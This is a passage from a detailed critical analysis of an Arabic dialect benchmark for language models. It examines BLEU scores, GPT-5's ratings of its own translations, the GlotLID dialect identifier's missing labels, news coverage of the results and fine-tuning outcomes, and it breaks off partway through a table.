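Every model had a lower BLEU score when translating into dialect than into standard Arabic. GPT-5's score was more than a third lower, and ALLaM's was about half as high. Al Kautsar and colleagues caution that the measures may exaggerate the gap, because they work better for a standardised language with plenty of text than for a dialect without fixed spelling.

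GPT-5 gets a BLEU score of 0.545 when translating Jordanian into Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), but only 0.233 in the other direction, although both scores come from the same pairs of texts. A Jordanian sentence usually has one obvious MSA equivalent with one correct spelling, while an MSA sentence has many acceptable Jordanian equivalents. The benchmark contains only one of these to compare the model's output with, and its translators were told not to translate word for word.

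*Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* provides direct evidence that very good translations can get low BLEU scores. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, had a BLEU of 23.6 out of 100 (0.236 on the scale used here) when translating travel phrases from English into Egyptian. Human raters scored 100 of those Egyptian sentences at 96.3 out of 100 for accuracy and 96.0 for dialect. The model's BLEU into MSA was only 16.4, so MSA is not always the easier target. According to the study, the models may have seen these phrases during training, which would inflate the scores.

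Egyptian is also the exception in ArabCulture-Dialogue. It is the only dialect for which GPT-5 got a higher BLEU score translating into the dialect than into MSA. People write a lot of Egyptian online, and its spelling is fairly settled, though unofficial. Both would help a model match a human translator's wording.

GPT-5, the judge, also rated the human versions, which gives another way to estimate the real gap. It gave the human MSA texts 4.182 overall and the human dialect texts 3.862, a drop of 0.32. On fluency, it rated the dialect texts 0.71 lower, though native speakers had written and reviewed them. Either the MSA texts are better written or the judge is harder on dialect. The ratings for GPT-5's own translations dropped by 0.24, less than for the human texts, so by this comparison it has no special weakness in writing dialect. The drop was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.67 for ALLaM and 1.66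 for Hala.

Much of the gap is therefore real for the open models. Hala and Qwen3 failed to write dialect at all, which spelling differences can't explain. GPT-5's gap in BLEU, however, may come mostly from how BLEU works.

The MSA texts began as drafts by an OpenAI model, which could widen the gap further, though this is an inference that the researchers do not discuss. BLEU compares a translation's wording with these texts, so GPT-5, also an OpenAI model, may have an advantage when translating into MSA. Its advantage over Gemini can't be large, because it leads by 0.004 into MSA and by 0.003 into dialect, where people wrote the reference texts. But if language models tend to choose similar formal phrases, the drafts would raise all the models' scores for translation into MSA without affecting their scores into dialect.

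Machine-made reference texts are now common in the field. According to WMT (2026), the main annual contest for machine translation, any reference translations in this year's test of scoring methods are machine output that people have corrected or software has selected.

### GPT-5 as the judge of its own work

GPT-5 rated its own dialect translations well above the human ones:

| Rating | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human translators |
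|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 4.915 | 4.518 | 4.131 |
| Fluency | 4.704 | 4.440 | 4.003 |
| Dialect correctness | 4.651 | 4.513 | 4.256 |
| Terminology | 4.925 | 4.623 | 4.320 |
| Overall | 4.530 | 4.188 | 3.862 |

GPT-5's translations may really be better than the human ones, since GPT-5 is a strong model and the human translators of ArabCulture-Dialogue earned less than $3 a dialogue. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a judge may prefer its own output because it is better, not because the judge is biased. The study therefore measures bias as the judge's score for its own output minus an independent, trustworthy score for the same output.

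The judge may also mark the translators down for following their instructions. The largest difference is in adequacy, and the judge compares each translation with the MSA original. The Emirati translator's switch from "the party" to "the wedding" was sensible, but a very strict grader could count it as a change of meaning. A model that translates more literally would avoid the deduction.

Gemini's ratings fit this explanation. GPT-5 also rated Gemini above the human translators on all five ratings, so a bias toward its own translations can't fully explain why the humans came last. That bias could still explain some of GPT-5's lead over Gemini. The two models score almost the same on BLEU and BERTScore, yet GPT-5 rated its own translations higher overall than Gemini's, by 0.34 into dialect and 0.12 into MSA.

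Studies in other languages show that a model's bias toward its own output can be strong enough to change a ranking. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 write test texts in four languages with little written material, such as Bemba and Aymara, translate them into English and grade the results. On average, each model ranked its own translations first. Each model translated texts in its own style better and also graded its own translations more generously, and these two biases added up. In ArabCulture-Dialogue, OpenAI models may have both drafted the test texts and graded the translations, though people revised the drafts.

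The bias was much smaller when the models translated from English into Bemba or Aymara. Translating from MSA into a dialect is more like that case because the source is also a well-documented language, so GPT-5's self-preference may be modest here. However, Bemba and Aymara are poor proxies for Syrian or Egyptian Arabic, and the study covered only three models.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that judge models did not prefer their own answers when they didn't know whose answer they were grading. Labelling an answer as the judge's own raised its score, even if the label was false. The judge in ArabCulture-Dialogue saw no labels, so they could not have swayed it. It could still have favoured familiar phrasing, an effect the study excluded by using a task designed to keep writing style and quality from distorting the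 comparison.

Even an unbiased judge might make the same mistakes as the translator. If GPT-5 wrongly treats a Saudi word as Emirati, it will use the word when translating and accept it when judging. That would inflate the rating for dialect correctness in particular, and hiding the translator's name from the judge would not help. A second judge from another company would reveal part of the problem, as long as it did not make the same error. Al Kautsar and colleagues used only GPT-5 as a judge.

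Other automatic measures may be no more reliable for dialect. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* found that COMET, a widely used measure trained on human ratings of translations, gives MSA higher scores even when the task calls for dialect. BLEU and a small judge model, GPT-5-nano, agreed much better with human judgments. But the comparison covered only four systems and 100 Egyptian sentences, and one of the systems was easy to rank last because it wrote mostly MSA.

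The two kinds of measure disagreed sharply in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025). Among the nine highest-ranked systems for English into Egyptian, GPT-4.1 as judge put Gemini 2.5 Pro first by nine points out of 100, while two versions of COMET put it last. COMET tends to score MSA higher than dialect, which may explain the disagreement if Gemini wrote more dialect than the other systems. The result also shows that an OpenAI judge can rate a competitor's model very highly.

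### The check against human raters

Al Kautsar and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with human ones for Moroccan, Egyptian, Lebanese and Emirati. They covered three translators (GPT-5, ALLaM and Qwen3), both directions, and two of the five ratings, adequacy and fluency. The table gives the average difference between judge and human for translations into dialect, where 0 is perfect agreement and 4 is the largest difference possible:

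| Dialect | Adequacy, GPT-5 | Adequacy, ALLaM | Adequacy, Qwen3 | Fluency, GPT-5 | Fluency, ALLaM | Fluency, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moroccan | 0.04 | 0.48 | 1.52 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Egyptian | 0.40 | 0.84 | 1.28 | 0.52 | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Lebanese | 0.04 | 0.60 | 1.76 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Emirati | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 1.68 | 3.40 |

The samples were probably small. Every figure is a multiple of 0.04, which suggests 25 translations for each combination of model, dialect and direction.

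The judge and the human raters agree very well on the adequacy of GPT-5's translations, which limits how much the judge could have overrated its own translations. If their scores differ by 0.04 on average, the judge can't have been too generous by more than 0.04 on average. In Egyptian it probably was too generous, by 0.3 or 0.4. GPT-5's average adequacy there was 4.95, so the human raters had almost no room to score higher and must mostly have scored lower. Even an excess of that size is only about half of the 0.78 by which GPT-5 beat the human translators on adequacy.

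The rest of that lead may exist because the human translations were rated too low. The check did not test this, since its raters saw translations from three models and none by humans. A blind test in which people graded both the human translations and GPT-5's would show whether GPT-5 outdid native speakers.

The judge's good agreement with human raters on GPT-5 is also weak evidence that it can tell good translations from bad ones, because nearly all of GPT-5's translations were good. The judge did badly on Qwen3's weaker translations, which are a harder test. Its adequacy rating for Qwen3's Lebanese was within one point of the human rating only 36% of the time. Al Kautsar and colleagues call the ratings "generally useful" but say that their reliability needs more study. The ratings can probably be trusted for large differences, such as GPT-5's lead over Hala, but not for small differences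 between weak models.

The judge and the raters disagreed so much on Qwen3's Emirati fluency that they must often have given opposite marks. Qwen3 wrote mostly MSA when asked for dialect. As in the earlier study of photograph descriptions, the Emirati raters may have rejected MSA as unnatural, while the judge accepted it as fluent.

Nobody checked the judge's ratings of dialect correctness against human ratings, although the models' scores vary most on this measure and it is the closest to what the benchmark was meant to test. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026) included such a check. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated how authentic each text's dialect was, and eight hired raters, two for each of four dialects, rated the same quality without knowing which model had written the text. They rated 7,200 texts, but a few hundred would be enough to find out whether Syrians agree with the score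 of 4.94 out of 5 that GPT-5 gave its own Syrian.

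## Continuing a conversation in a named dialect

In the named-dialect task, which Al Kautsar and colleagues call "dialect steering", a model is given a conversation and adds one line in a specified country's dialect. This is closer than translation to what people want from a chatbot, because the model has to produce the content of the reply as well as its wording. The claim that the best models get the dialect right only about half the time comes from this task.

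### The instructions and the scores

The instructions are in English. They describe the model as a helpful assistant that writes in a particular dialect, such as Emirati, and include a short code for that dialect. They require one natural line without translation or commentary. Each model also continued conversations in MSA for comparison.

In all three examples in the paper, the conversation so far is in MSA, but the reply has to be in dialect. In one, Hazim and Salem exchange Eid greetings in formal Arabic, and the model has to write Salem's next line in Emirati. Real users would rarely ask for this, because someone who wants an answer in Emirati would probably write in Emirati, and the model could match their dialect.

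GPT-5 judged the quality of every line from 1 to 5, including its own lines. The researchers converted each rating *s* to a scale from 0 to 1:

quality = (*s* − 1)/4

GPT-5's average of 0.956 therefore corresponds to a rating of 4.82 out of 5. The paper does not include the judge's instructions for this task, so it is unclear how many marks a good line in the wrong variety should lose. Hala's scores suggest that such lines did lose some. In the translation task, Hala had written almost pure MSA when the target was dialect. Here it got 0.829 for its MSA lines and 0.612 for lines that should have been in dialect.

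The second score ignores quality. The researchers ran each line through GlotLID, an automatic language identifier, and counted how often it gave exactly the language code they had assigned to the country. This share is the strict country score. The averages, without any extra training, were:

| Model | Strict country score | Quality, dialect | Quality, MSA | Identified as MSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
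| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.505 | 0.924 | 0.895 | 0.757 |
| GPT-5 | 0.454 | 0.956 | 0.931 | 0.718 |
| ALLaM-7B-Instruct | 0.363 | 0.817 | 0.894 | 0.827 |
| Jais-2-8B-Chat | 0.208 | 0.730 | 0.860 | 0.789 |
| Command R7B Arabic | 0.186 | 0.716 | 0.843 | 0.794 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.164 | 0.604 | 0.793 | 0.780 |
| SILMA-9B-Instruct | 0.078 | 0.591 | 0.768 | 0.666 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.064 | 0.516 | 0.739 | 0.785 |
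| Qwen3-8B | 0.041 | 0.430 | 0.549 | 0.827 |
| Fanar-1-9B | 0.038 | 0.621 | 0.792 | 0.776 |
| Jais-Adapted-7B-Chat | 0.022 | 0.599 | 0.782 | 0.827 |
| Hala-9B | 0.016 | 0.612 | 0.829 | 0.874 |

GPT-5 and Gemini got higher quality ratings in dialect than in MSA, which again contradicts the paper's abstract. The other ten models got lower ratings in dialect. GPT-5 was rated highest for quality, though it was also the judge, and Gemini matched the target country more often. The five-point gap between them on the strict score is too large to be luck with this many lines.

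### How GlotLID picks a language

*GlotLID* (Kargaran, Imani and colleagues, 2023) introduced the identifier, which is designed to sort text by language, including many languages that earlier programs did not cover. The first version covered 1,665 languages. Version 3 has 2,102 labels, according to its documentation.

Each label combines a language code with a script, so *arb_Arab* means MSA in Arabic letters. The three-letter codes come from ISO 639-3, an international standard for identifying languages. English is *eng*, Egyptian Arabic is *arz* and Moroccan Arabic is *ary*.

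ISO codes stand for varieties of speech, which do not always match countries. *Gulf Arabic*, an entry in the language catalogue Glottolog, gives the code *afb* for a variety spoken in several Gulf states, and the ISO standard has no separate code for Emirati. For Yemen, the standard has different codes for the speech of Sanaa, of Hadramawt and of the area around Taiz and Aden, but none for Yemeni Arabic as a whole.

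To identify a text, GlotLID first breaks each word into pieces of two to five letters. The Moroccan word for "now", دابا, contains the pieces دا, داب and ابا, among others. GlotLID has learned a list of 256 numbers for each piece and for common whole words, and it averages these lists over the text. From the average it calculates a score *s* for every language and turns the scores into probabilities:

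P(language) = e^(*s* of that language) / (sum of e^*s* over all languages)

GlotLID labels each line with the language that has the highest probability. Suppose a line gets 0.35 for Najdi Arabic, which is spoken in central Saudi Arabia, 0.30 for Gulf Arabic and 0.20 for MSA. GlotLID labels it Najdi. If the target was Gulf Arabic, the line counts as wrong, just as it would if GlotLID had given Moroccan Arabic a probability of 1.

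GlotLID can only assign the labels it has, so it identifies text in a variety without a label as some other language, usually a closely related one. Kargaran and colleagues call this an "out-of-model cousin" error.

Identifiers can also confuse closely related languages when each has its own label. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) describes a rival identifier of the same type as GlotLID. Its previous version confused Arabic dialects so often that the team merged eight of them into a single Arabic label. The team also tested GlotLID on tweets by 94 people who write Serbian in Latin letters. Serbian is very close to Croatian and Bosnian, and GlotLID recognised it for only about a quarter of the 94. GlotLID's documentation reports near-perfect averages for version 2 on its own test set, but Fedorova and colleagues point out that an average over many languages can hide poor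 results on similar ones.

The documentation also advises against using GlotLID on very short sentences. GPT-5 probably benefited from the length of its replies. The three printed ones have 23, 25 and 34 words, while a line in the human dialogues averages seven. Gemma 2's Moroccan reply has only four words, which gives an identifier much less text to work with.

### Four countries at exactly zero

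The researchers give scores by country for the best model of each type:

| Country | GPT-5, quality | GPT-5, strict score | ALLaM, strict score | Gemma 2, strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 0.968 | 0.988 | 0.660 | 0.182 |
| Egypt | 0.962 | 0.908 | 0.816 | 0.682 |
| Tunisia | 0.958 | 0.893 | 0.604 | 0.084 |
| Syria | 0.952 | 0.733 | 0.545 | 0.224 |
| Lebanon | 0.959 | 0.729 | 0.664 | 0.279 |
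| Palestine | 0.966 | 0.610 | 0.411 | 0.211 |
| Jordan | 0.969 | 0.552 | 0.433 | 0.172 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.959 | 0.511 | 0.579 | 0.217 |
| Algeria | 0.963 | 0.045 | 0.049 | 0.082 |
| Libya | 0.951 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Sudan | 0.947 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.947 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Yemen | 0.917 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

GPT-5's results were about half only for Jordan and Saudi Arabia. GlotLID recognised nearly all of GPT-5's Moroccan, Egyptian and Tunisian lines, but none of its Libyan, Sudanese, Emirati or Yemeni ones.

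Three fine-tuned models also scored zero for the same four countries, so none of the roughly 6,000 lines from six models matched. Poor writing alone is unlikely to explain this, because GlotLID labelled 8% of Gemma 2's Tunisian lines correctly even though the model's Tunisian was poor. The simplest explanation is that GlotLID cannot output the codes that the researchers assigned to these countries, in which case a native speaker would also score zero.

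In an appendix, Al Kautsar and colleagues similarly blame part of the models' variable results on a mismatch between GlotLID's labels and the benchmark's country dialects. They do not list the codes they assigned, but the results indicate which ones GlotLID can give. It clearly has labels for Moroccan, Egyptian, Tunisian, Levantine and Najdi Arabic, and almost certainly one for Algerian. It also seems to have one for Iraqi Arabic, since Hugging Face's *fineweb-2*, a collection of web text sorted with GlotLID, has a folder for that code. The language site Verbix lists ISO codes for Libyan (*ayl*) and Sudanese (*apd*), but GlotLID never gave either country's target code in the published scores. One line of code prints all of GlotLID's labels, so the researchers could have checked which dialects it covers before running the test.

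The appendix gives two conflicting explanations for the Emirati score of zero. One passage says that GlotLID labelled the Emirati replies *afb*, the broad code for Gulf Arabic, instead of giving them a label for Emirati alone. A later passage says that *afb* was the target code and that GlotLID often assigned *ars*, the code for Najdi, instead. If *afb* was the target, replies labelled *afb* would have counted as correct. The printed examples support the second explanation, because GlotLID labelled all three Emirati replies *ars*. But if it had mislabelled replies only "often", the score would have been above zero.

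A reply's dialect label may not reflect its vocabulary. GPT-5's Emirati reply, which was labelled Najdi, suggests visiting friends at home after the Eid prayer and then having everyone over for coffee and sweets. It uses *shū* for "what" and *ir-rabʿ* for "friends", the same words that the Emirati translator chose in the wedding dialogue. A speaker from central Saudi Arabia would normally say *wish* for "what". The Najdi label is therefore weak evidence of whether this reply would sound Saudi to an Emirati.

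Algeria's score is probably unreliable too, even though it isn't zero. Gemma 2 scored slightly higher than GPT-5 there, despite a far lower quality rating. *Finding Moroccan Arabic (Darija) in Fineweb 2* describes similar confusion in another identifier, Gherbal, which had no Algerian label and labelled Algerian and Tunisian text as Moroccan. GlotLID seems to have an Algerian label but hardly ever uses it.

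The number of lines used for these scores is also uncertain. Algeria's 0.045 cannot be a share of all 271 Algerian dialogues, because 12 matches would give 0.044 and 13 would give 0.048. It fits 11 matches out of 244, and the scores for other countries also fit totals about a tenth below the full number. The researchers may have set the remaining dialogues aside for fine-tuning. The averages below use the full numbers of dialogues, but using the smaller totals would hardly change them.

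### Recalculating the average

The four countries at zero account for 1,051 of the 3,471 dialogues. If GlotLID cannot give their codes, even a perfect model would score at most

(3,471 − 1,051) / 3,471 ≈ 0.70

GPT-5's score of 0.454 is therefore out of 0.70, not 1. Without the four countries, its average is about 0.66. Gemini has no published scores by country, but if it also got zero for those four, its average for the other nine would be about 0.72.

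The researchers also report a region score, which counts a line as correct if GlotLID places it anywhere in the right region. For GPT-5, the two kinds of score compare as follows:

| Region | Dialogues | Average strict country score | Region score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf | 817 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Levant | 1,097 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Nile | 521 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| North Africa | 1,036 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| All | 3,471 | 0.46 | 0.73 |

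The overall region score of 0.73 is an average weighted by the number of dialogues:

(817 × 0.609 + 1,097 × 0.646 + 521 × 0.731 + 1,036 × 0.929) / 3,471 ≈ 0.73

The same calculation gives about 0.60 for ALLaM and 0.31 for Gemma 2. All three models score much higher by region than by country, so the strict score exaggerated how badly they did, but their ranking stays the same.

North Africa's score rises the most. At least 85% of GPT-5's Algerian and Libyan lines must have received a North African label, or the region score could not have reached 0.93. Nearly all of those labels were for a different country in the region.

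The four Levantine countries probably share a single language code, because the region score there is no higher than the strict one. If Jordan and Syria had different codes, GlotLID would surely have labelled some Jordanian replies as Syrian, and the region score would have counted those as correct. Verbix lists two codes, *apc* for the north and *ajp* for the south, but the ISO standard merged *ajp* into *apc* in 2023. If the researchers used *apc* for all four countries, the strict score counted a Lebanese reply to a request for Jordanian as a match, which would make it lenient in the Levant even though it would be impossible to satisfy in Libya.

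GlotLID's results on MSA serve as a control, because models write MSA more readily than any dialect. GlotLID classified only 71.8% of GPT-5's MSA lines as MSA. GPT-5 may have used dialect in some of the others, since the task called for conversation, but in the translation task its MSA was as free of dialect as the human versions, according to ALDi. Hala writes almost entirely in MSA, yet GlotLID still failed to identify about one in eight of Hala's lines as MSA.

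We cannot use the control to work out how much to add to the dialect scores, because GlotLID's accuracy varies so much between varieties. It recognised GPT-5's Moroccan far more reliably than GPT-5's MSA, perhaps partly because Moroccan has words and spellings that few other varieties share. The control does show that very good Arabic can score 0.7.

### How "half the time" reached the news

MBZUAI described the result fairly accurately in July. It reported that an automatic identifier matched GPT-5's text to the right country 45% of the time, and that the score for the Emirates, Libya, Sudan and Yemen was zero "even for GPT-5". It did not mention that the researchers partly blamed the labels. Without that caveat, readers would conclude that GPT-5 cannot write any acceptable Emirati.

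By August, some reports no longer mentioned GlotLID, the dialect identifier. Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI builds first cultural benchmark for Arabic AI* reported that models produced the correct dialect in only about half of cases, but the scores are based on GlotLID's labels, which may not match the dialect the models wrote. "About half" also overstates most models' scores. Only Gemini and GPT-5 scored near one half, while nine of the twelve models scored 0.21 or less.

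North Africa was GPT-5's best region on this task, and Morocco and Tunisia were among its three best countries. Yet the same report lists North African dialogues among the most difficult overall, and the smaller models struggled with them on the multiple-choice task.

MBZUAI's article also makes a more basic error. It says that Hala and Qwen3 barely produced dialect, "scoring 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale where zero means pure MSA". That scale is ALDi, but the figures are strict country scores, meaning that GlotLID matched about 2% of Hala's lines and 4% of Qwen3's to the target country. A model that answered every request in fluent Moroccan would also have a low strict score, although its text would be very far from MSA.

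The conclusion about the two models is still roughly right. Their ALDi scores in the translation task were 0.06 and 0.10, so they wrote mostly MSA there. But the two measures are not interchangeable. Fanar's strict score of 0.038 is about the same as Qwen3's, yet its translations into dialect had an ALDi score of 0.44. MBZUAI also calls Qwen3 an Arabic model, but it is a multilingual model from Alibaba.

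### A Saudi reply to an Emirati

There is a good case for keeping a strict score despite these problems. An Emirati company that wants a chatbot to greet customers in Emirati would not accept one that sounds Saudi, yet a region score would count every Saudi reply as a success. It would also count replies in Yemeni, which many classifications place outside the Gulf group, and Moroccan replies to a Libyan user. Al Kautsar and colleagues defend the strict score because many practical systems treat dialect as a single label, and they say they read it together with the quality ratings and region scores.

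Sudan shows how much a region score can hide. The benchmark's Nile region contains only Egypt and Sudan. GPT-5 scored 0.731 for the region and 0.908 for Egypt, so the share *x* of its Sudanese lines that counted as correct for the region is roughly

(265 × 0.908 + 256*x*) / 521 = 0.731, which gives *x* ≈ 0.55

None of these lines received the Sudanese target code, so GlotLID almost certainly labelled them Egyptian. If GPT-5 did write Egyptian, more than half of its replies would have sounded foreign to a Sudanese user, even though the region score counted them as correct. But GlotLID might label even perfect Sudanese as Egyptian if it has no label for Sudanese.

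Leaving out the four countries at zero could also bias the average. They have GPT-5's four lowest quality ratings, although only Yemen's is clearly lower than the rest. Yemen, the Emirates and Sudan also came last when GPT-5 rated the dialect correctness of its own translations. Little written text is probably available in these dialects, which would make it harder to build an identifier for them and to train a language model on them. GPT-5 may therefore be weakest in the dialects for which GlotLID has no usable label. If so, the average of 0.66 for the other nine countries overstates its performance across all 13.

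Some evidence about Emirati doesn't depend on GlotLID or GPT-5. Raters in the study by Kadaoui and colleagues put GPT-4o's Emirati last by a wide margin among the four dialects it wrote. The raters may have been demanding, but the strict score is meant to capture failures such as a lack of authenticity.

### Lines that belong to several countries

Better labels would not fully solve the problem, because many sentences are natural in more than one country. Gemma 2's Emirati reply wishes Hazim well for the year and asks God to bless and protect him. Saudis and many other Arabs could say the same thing. GlotLID labelled the reply Najdi, so it would have counted as wrong even if an Emirati had written it.

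Keleg and Magdy (2023) argue in *Arabic Dialect Identification under Scrutiny* that giving each sentence a single dialect label is a major limitation, especially for short sentences. Robinson and colleagues cite this study for the finding that 66% of apparent errors were not errors, which is based on checks by seven native speakers. Al Kautsar and colleagues also cite it in the appendix where they acknowledge that dialect identification is not a single-label task.

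Keleg and Magdy use the term "maximal accuracy" for the best score that even a perfect identifier could expect on such data. In a simple case, let *p*₁ be the share of sentences that fit only one country, *p*₂ the share that fit two equally well, and so on. An identifier that has to name one country can then only guess between the equally good ones:

maximal accuracy = *p*₁ + *p*₂/2 + *p*₃/3 + …

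Suppose half of a model's replies fit only the target country, 30% fit two countries and 20% fit four. The expected score is 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.70, even if every reply is flawless and the identifier makes no mistakes. Nobody has measured these shares for the named-dialect task, so its real maximum is unknown.

A strict score also rewards a model for exaggerating the dialect, because replies full of words unique to one country are easier to identify than relaxed ones. People don't put a local marker in every sentence. *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP* (2025) found that even lists of dialect words are not always distinctive of their dialects. It also found that a sentence's ALDi score is a better guide than its length to how many dialects it fits. Replies close to MSA tend to be acceptable in many places, so a single country label means little for them.

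An alternative is to check each country separately. *LahjatBERT*, an online dialect classifier, maps every country where a sentence would be valid, at a confidence level the user sets. A test based on this method could accept a reply that is valid in the Emirates even if it is also valid elsewhere. According to the site, though, text close to MSA may be marked as valid in many countries, so a model could pass by avoiding dialect altogether. Also requiring a minimum ALDi score would mostly prevent this.

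Al Kautsar and colleagues could also use GlotLID's probabilities to give the kind of partial credit that AL-QASIDA gives. Averaging the probabilities would separate near misses from clear failures, although it would not help with countries whose codes GlotLID lacks.

### Two missing tests

The easiest useful test would be to run GlotLID on the human-written dialogues. Each one has a correct reply in dialect, which a native speaker wrote to fill the same gap the models filled. GPT-5's score of 0.552 would be strong evidence of a weakness if human Jordanian replies matched Jordan's code 90% of the time, but no evidence of one if they also matched about 55% of the time. The researchers report no GlotLID scores for human text.

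This comparison would have to account for length, because the human replies are probably much shorter than GPT-5's. The researchers could cut GPT-5's replies to a similar length or ask the model for short ones.

Native speakers could answer the question more directly. They would read replies without knowing which model wrote them or which country's dialect was intended, and say whether someone from their own country might have written each one. They could then guess where the writer came from. Mixing in replies written by people would show how often native speakers reject authentic text. With 50 replies per country from each model, this would take 650 judgements per model from each rater group and cover all 13 countries, including Libya, Sudan, the Emirates and Yemen. The researchers' published check of GPT-5's ratings against human ratings covers only translation, so the results include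 no Arabic speaker's judgement of the dialect in these replies.

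## Training models to speak a dialect, and the newer models of 2026

GPT-5's low scores in the named-dialect task may be largely due to GlotLID's labels, but most of the small open models clearly write poor dialect. Al Kautsar and colleagues tried to improve three of them, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. They report results for translation and the named-dialect task, but not for the multiple-choice task.

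### What the models trained on

In this kind of fine-tuning, the model gets a conversation along with the line that a native speaker wrote next. The training program looks up the probability that the model gave to each word of that line, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise those probabilities. It tries to make this number, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = −(ln *P*(first word) + ln *P*(second word) + …)

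Suppose the native speaker wrote the Moroccan word *dāba* ("now") and the model gave it a probability of 0.01. The word then adds 4.6 to the loss, compared with 0.7 if the probability were 0.5. Training therefore adjusts the model most for words it gave a low probability, and in dialect text many of those are local words.

Al Kautsar and colleagues do not say how they split the dialogues between training and testing, or how long they trained the models. The best clue to the split is that most of the strict country scores are consistent with totals about a tenth smaller than the full number of dialogues.

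The researchers probably trained on the remaining tenth, which would be about 350 dialogues for all 13 countries. Only 29 of those would be for Morocco, with roughly 1,500 words of Moroccan Arabic, or about three pages. The researchers describe their training data as limited.

### Better Moroccan, worse Egyptian

MBZUAI publicised Gemma's improvement in Moroccan, which was by far the largest. The table gives Gemma's scores for the nine countries above zero, with the judge model's quality ratings:

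| Country | Strict score before | Strict score after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 0.182 | 0.563 | 0.551 | 0.568 |
| Tunisia | 0.084 | 0.209 | 0.522 | 0.535 |
| Palestine | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.616 | 0.632 |
| Jordan | 0.172 | 0.153 | 0.656 | 0.674 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.217 | 0.187 | 0.673 | 0.645 |
| Syria | 0.224 | 0.194 | 0.625 | 0.604 |
| Algeria | 0.082 | 0.012 | 0.568 | 0.560 |
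| Lebanon | 0.279 | 0.175 | 0.629 | 0.584 |
| Egypt | 0.682 | 0.506 | 0.695 | 0.616 |

Based on test-set sizes inferred from the scores, Gemma gained 94 matches in Moroccan and 28 in Tunisian but lost 103 in the other seven dialects, including 42 in Egyptian. The average over all countries rose from 0.164 to 0.170, which is within sampling error. The small drops for Palestine, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and Syria could also be due to chance, but the drops for Egypt, Lebanon and Algeria are too large to be.

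GlotLID recognised three times as many of Gemma's Moroccan lines as Moroccan after training, but GPT-5 rated their quality hardly any higher. ALLaM did better in Moroccan on both measures without extra training, with a strict score of 0.660 and a quality rating of 0.799. Gemma's Egyptian got worse on both measures.

The training looks somewhat better when judged by the region scores. The share of Gemma's North African replies that got any North African label doubled, from 0.284 to 0.574. That is about 270 more replies, but strict matches in the region rose by only about 105. Many of the rest were probably Algerian or Libyan replies that GlotLID labelled Moroccan or Tunisian. The score fell in the other three regions. Weighted by the number of dialogues, Gemma's overall region score rose from about 0.31 to 0.35.

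### Does training help only distinctive dialects?

Al Kautsar and colleagues attribute the uneven results to how easily each dialect can be told apart from its neighbours. They argue that fine-tuning helps when a dialect has "separable cues" that the training examples reinforce. Moroccan has many words that few other dialects share, so even a small set of examples can teach a model to use them. Syrian is easier to write fluently, but a model tends to slip into general Levantine or something close to MSA, especially on ordinary subjects.

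They print an example in which two friends discuss preparations for Ramadan. Before training, Gemma's "Moroccan" reply was a short line about making ghee that night, which GlotLID labelled Levantine. After training, Gemma wrote:

بصح، باش نستاهل الشهر الفضيل، نعمل السلو والسحلب باش نحتفظو به حتى رمضان

The researchers translate this as saying that, to be ready for the blessed month, "we make" sellou (a sweet of toasted flour and nuts) and sahlab and keep them until Ramadan. The new line uses *bāsh*, the North African word for "so that", twice, but it mixes two grammars. The verb for "keep", *naḥtafẓū*, has the North African ending for "we", while the verb for "make", *naʿmal*, lacks it and would mean "I make" to a Moroccan. Gemma seems to have picked up some conspicuous Moroccan features without the matching grammar, which would explain why GlotLID recognised more of its lines but the judge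 barely raised its ratings.

An Emirati example fits the explanation less well. Gemma's reply after training includes *ʿashān* ("so that") and *nshūf* ("we see"), which the researchers highlight as distinctive. Both words are common in the Emirates, but just as common in Egypt.

Egyptian also doesn't fit this account well. It has plenty of distinctive words, and GlotLID recognised 91% of GPT-5's Egyptian lines, yet Gemma lost more matches in Egyptian than in any other dialect. Gemma's level before training probably matters too. It already wrote recognisable Egyptian, so a few dozen examples had little to add. The researchers report one fine-tuned version of each model, which suggests that they trained it on all 13 dialects together. If so, changes to the weights that helped with Moroccan could have damaged Gemma's existing Egyptian. Training a separate copy on Egyptian alone would show whether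 the other dialects caused the loss.

A shift towards general Levantine would not explain the drop in Lebanese either, because any Levantine reply probably counts as correct there under the strict score. More of Gemma's Lebanese replies must have been classified as something other than Levantine, perhaps MSA. Its translations into dialect did move closer to MSA, and their average ALDi score fell from 0.53 before training to 0.41 afterwards.

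The other two models gained more on the strict score, though they started lower. Llama's average rose from 0.064 to 0.127 and Qwen3's from 0.041 to 0.077. Both remained well below ALLaM's 0.363, and even the fine-tuned Gemma scored below two Arabic-centric models that had not been fine-tuned, Jais-2-8B-Chat and Command R7B Arabic.

Training improved quality most in Qwen3's MSA lines, whose rating rose from 0.549 to 0.800, while the rating for its dialect lines rose from 0.430 to 0.536. Qwen3 surely knew MSA already, so the training probably taught it to answer with a single natural line, as the task required. Hala's further training seems to have had a similar effect on its multiple-choice scores.

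### Translations in the right variety with the wrong meaning

In translation into dialect, the judge's overall rating rose for Gemma and Llama and fell for Qwen3. In the other direction it fell for all three. Each cell gives the rating before and after training:

| Model | Into | Meaning (adequacy) | Right variety | Overall |
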